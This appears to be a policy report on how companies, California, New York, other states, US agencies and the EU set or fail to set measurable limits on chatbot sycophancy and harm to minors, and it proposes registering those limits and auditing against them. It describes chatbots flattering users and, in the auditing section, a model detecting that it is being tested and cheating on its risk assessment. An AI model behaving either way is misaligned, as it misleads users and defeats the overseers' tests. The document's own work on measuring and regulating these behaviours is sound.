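OpenAI publishes tables of behavior scores with each major model. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI puts no number on its "safety bar" and calls its results on jailbreaks, including any regressions, "directional rather than definitive". Readers can see that a score got worse, but not how much worse it would have to get before OpenAI held the model back.

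For some other dangers, OpenAI does link test findings to specific consequences. Under its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks, it treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, which meant extra safeguards. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the framework on April 15, 2025, ten days before the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

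Anthropic publishes sycophancy results from audits and from live conversations, but it doesn't appear to have announced a score that would stop a release. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its formal safety commitments, covers catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation but doesn't publish the number.

A company could bind itself to a limit without any new law. American consumer protection law forbids businesses to deceive their customers, so a company that advertised a 5% limit on its capitulation rate and knowingly released a version at 9% would risk a lawsuit. Suing over a promise to take sycophancy seriously would be much harder, which gives companies a good reason to keep their promises vague.

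### California

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, which may include general assistants. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

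From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. They must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The number of referrals can't show whether an update is safer, because it could rise if the chatbot recognizes distress more often or if more people in distress use it. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular third-party audits with published summaries, according to *SB 243*, a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A year later, the committee's list of duties under existing law included no audits.

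California later passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, which disputes liability. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 10, 2026, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. As Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026), operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators that admit children must submit to independent audits and assess the risks before releasing a new or "substantially modified" chatbot.

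This assessment requirement comes closer to a limit than anything in SB 243. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the assessment must state which research and benchmarks the company relied on. The company still chooses the benchmarks, and these accounts of the law describe no required passing score. The meaning of "substantially modified" is also unsettled. Brinsa suggests that a memory upgrade or a round of training that makes the chatbot warmer could each require a new assessment. If courts read the phrase narrowly, a personality update like the one in April 2025 might not require one.

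The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the June version of the bill, which defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". That version required operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies, meaning those sycophantic enough that they would likely substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices.

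A tester couldn't apply that definition by reading replies alone. They would need the company's internal documents to show a purpose, an A/B test to show an effect on engagement, and a study of users to show an effect on autonomy. The definition also seems to exclude flattery that the company didn't intend and that doesn't bring users back. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release about the bill as passed, uses the phrase "excessive praise or flattery". Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent it, and families can sue if they are harmed. This phrase is easier to apply to a reply, but it might miss a chatbot that calmly takes the user's side in every quarrel.

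Adam's Law sets numeric limits on chat time. By default, a child can chat for up to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. The daily limit prevents a child from getting around the hourly one with many short sessions. Memory of earlier conversations is also off by default, with an exception for some 16- and 17-year-olds. This default may reduce sycophancy more than the clause on flattery does, given how much memory increased sycophancy in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

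### New York and the other states

New York already had a law on companion chatbots that requires disclosure and a suicide protocol. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter one, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the new law prohibits a dozen kinds of behavior toward users under 18, and that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, lists "flattery or sycophancy" among the behaviors prohibited in the bill that both houses passed.

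The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), an earlier text of the bill, defines neither word. It applies "at any point" in a conversation and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Read literally, it sets a limit of zero and specifies no test. Suppose a chatbot sends minors a million replies a week and flatters them in one of every thousand. If a court counted each flattering reply as a violation and imposed the maximum penalty, the company would owe $25 million a week. A court probably wouldn't do this, but the company can't know in advance what rate the state would tolerate, and no finite test can prove that its chatbot never flatters minors.

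The same text prohibits unsolicited questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. A chatbot that asked a teenager how they were coping after a bad exam might break that rule. The safest way to comply would be to make the chatbot cold, and the text includes no second measure to prevent this. It allows the attorney general to issue regulations, which could supply definitions and a test.

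By September 2026, 12 states had companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all 12 require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI and a protocol for suicidal users. Most also require "reasonable measures" to protect minors from emotional manipulation or from features that maximize engagement, such as points and rewards. Connecticut instead forbids a company from offering minors a chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations is still capable of failing, so a measured failure rate would be of little use to a company there unless courts took it into account.

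Most of these protections are for children. An adult who used ChatGPT in April 2025 would get little from them, except where a company that couldn't determine users' ages applied the children's rules to everybody.

### Federal agencies, attorneys general and Europe

Forty-two state attorneys general wrote to several AI developers in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", which they called dark patterns that impair people's autonomy. They asked for safety tests before release and for outside auditors who could publish their findings without the company's approval. They implied that they might take enforcement action, but they did not set an acceptable rate of such outputs.

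In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children, before and after release. Such an inquiry can uncover a company's internal thresholds, but it doesn't set any. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed what evidence a mental health device built on generative AI would need. The FDA's device rules apply only to products with a medical purpose, so they don't cover an ordinary chatbot that people use for support.

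The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behavior, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers a system's effect as well as its purpose. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't say how much distortion is material, so a company that wants to test a system against the ban has to choose its own threshold.

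The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, more closely resembles a limit. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and are asked to define measurable risk levels and decide in advance which they will accept. The developers choose those levels themselves, and the code focuses on large-scale manipulation, so a developer could easily comply even if its chatbot flatters people about their marriages.

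| Rule or commitment | Measure? | Number? | Fixed before the test? | Can outsiders check? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's behavior tests | Yes | None published for release | Not publicly | Only what OpenAI publishes | OpenAI decides |
| Anthropic's sycophancy tests | Yes | None published for release | Not publicly | In part, with its open-source audit tool | Anthropic decides |
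| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold | Yes | Not public | Not publicly | No | Google DeepMind decides |
| California, SB 243 | Crisis referrals | Only for break reminders | Reminders only | Annual report from July 2027 | Private lawsuits |
| California, Adam's Law | Chosen by the company | Only for time | Time limits only | Independent audits | Lawsuits, including by families |
| New York's 2026 law | None for flattery | In effect, zero | Yes, but with no test | Attorney general can investigate | Damages, shutdown, deletion of data |
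| Attorneys general's letter | No | No | No | Asks for outside audits | Possible enforcement |
| FTC inquiry | Asks what companies use | No | No | FTC staff | None directly |
| EU ban on manipulation | No | No | No | Regulators | Large fines |
| EU code of practice | Chosen by the company | Chosen by the company | Yes | EU's AI Office | Depends on duties under the AI Act |
| FDA change control plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | FDA | Seizure or injunction |

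Only the last row has a firm answer in every column, and it applies to medical devices.

### Lawsuits

Courts can punish a company even where no statute sets a limit. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. Calvert expects the Florida case to give other plaintiffs a model and lawmakers a list of things to ban (*Why Regulate Chatbots?*, 2026). OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a court had combined several private cases into one California proceeding and that more were on the way.

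Lawsuits can reveal what a company knew. An investigator would do well to start with Georgetown Law's open questions about the April 2025 update: which safety metrics OpenAI used, how the update scored on them, what score it needed, who approved the release, and what the testers had written. But lawsuits come after the harm, and a settlement may leave other companies with no rule to follow. The New York State Senate noted that in early 2026 Character.AI and Google settled several cases involving minors.

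A company that met a sensible recorded limit could cite that in court as evidence of care, but one that released an update after failing its own limit would have documented that it knew of the problem. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against recording a numerical limit, so companies may not set one unless a regulator requires all of them to.

### Who could hold the limits and tests

American law requires sponsors of most drug trials to register them in a public database, with the outcomes they plan to measure, so that readers can later see whether a sponsor changed the outcomes. A chatbot company could register its limits in the same way without revealing its test prompts. It would publish a digital fingerprint of the file containing the prompts, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing the file would change the code, so an auditor could later check that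 the company had used the registered prompts.

A fingerprint alone wouldn't stop a company from registering ten sets of limits and revealing only the one its update met. The registry would have to accept only one entry per update and keep entries for updates that failed or that the company withdrew.

| Who | What it could hold | What it would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Development tests and a copy of the limits | Overall results on the sequestered test, but not its prompts |
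| Auditor | Sequestered prompts and graders | The finished product, the old version, human labels, and a log of every candidate tested |
| Regulator | The registry | Limits before the test, results after it, and the reasons for any override |
| Standards body | Definitions, scripts and labeled examples for checking graders | Results from many companies, and studies linking scores to harm |

Dividing the work this way would keep any one organization from writing, taking and grading the same test. The auditor is the hardest role to fill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), sent on behalf of industry groups, argued that there weren't yet enough AI auditors and that audits could expose business secrets.

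According to a CalMatters summary, probably of a version before the final one, California's SB 1119 requires an auditor to report whether the operator established policies to comply with the law and followed them. The lead auditor signs under penalty of perjury. Such an audit could find that a company had fully followed its flattery policy even though its chatbot had become more flattering, if the policy set no numerical limit. The June version of the bill required the state's attorney general to write audit regulations by January 2028. Those regulations could also require auditors to check the chatbot against a registered limit, which would fix this problem.

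Auditors also need to know whether the chatbot could detect it was being tested. In a letter, the University of San Diego complained that California's bills didn't clearly require companies to assess the risk of a model cheating on its risk assessment. Mixing test conversations with realistic ones and comparing the results with live use would help detect this.

### Objections

Companies object that testing every update would slow them down. Committee analysts recorded one group's argument that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The automated part of a test is cheap, so the main cost is paying people to check the grader. Labeling 1,000 replies from each of two versions, at two minutes per reply, would take them about 67 hours. OpenAI could easily do that for every update, but it would be a burden for a company with five employees. A regulator could therefore let small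 companies use a standards body's shared test and require audits only above a certain number of users. The delay would also be short compared with the weeks that a careful staged release already takes.

Some rules are also too broad. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the state's bill covered tutoring software, coding assistants and research tools, and banned normal, helpful behavior. Legislators later replaced "advanced chatbot" with "AI companion", which may have addressed part of the complaint. A limit based on measured sycophancy would address more of it, because a coding assistant that rarely flatters users would pass.

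The free-speech objection is more serious for a ban than for a limit that a company sets itself. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts laws that control what people say, and a law against flattery or a chatbot's "personal opinions" restricts words based on their meaning. It remains unsettled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it is at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI. A duty to register a limit and publish the result would leave the company free to decide how its chatbot talks, and American courts are generally more tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose facts about their products. A company could still argue that a sycophancy score is a disputed opinion and not a fact, which is another reason to begin by measuring how often a chatbot gives in to users on questions that have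 known answers.

The strongest objection is that a law could lock in a bad measure, and SB 1119's history shows how easily this could happen. The Assembly committee's analysis repeated the "49% more often" figure from the study by Cheng and colleagues, which is actually a difference in percentage points, and wrongly described it as covering deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior. A limit based on that sentence would have used the wrong baseline and the wrong prompts.

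The law should therefore require companies to register limits and report results, and leave the measures and numbers to regulations or standards that experts can revise. But the people who revise a standard can also weaken it. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. These companies would also benefit from an easy benchmark. Publishing every proposed change with existing chatbots' scores on the old and new tests would make a weaker standard easy to spot. Each measure could also expire after, say, two years unless someone produced new evidence that chatbots with better scores treat people better.
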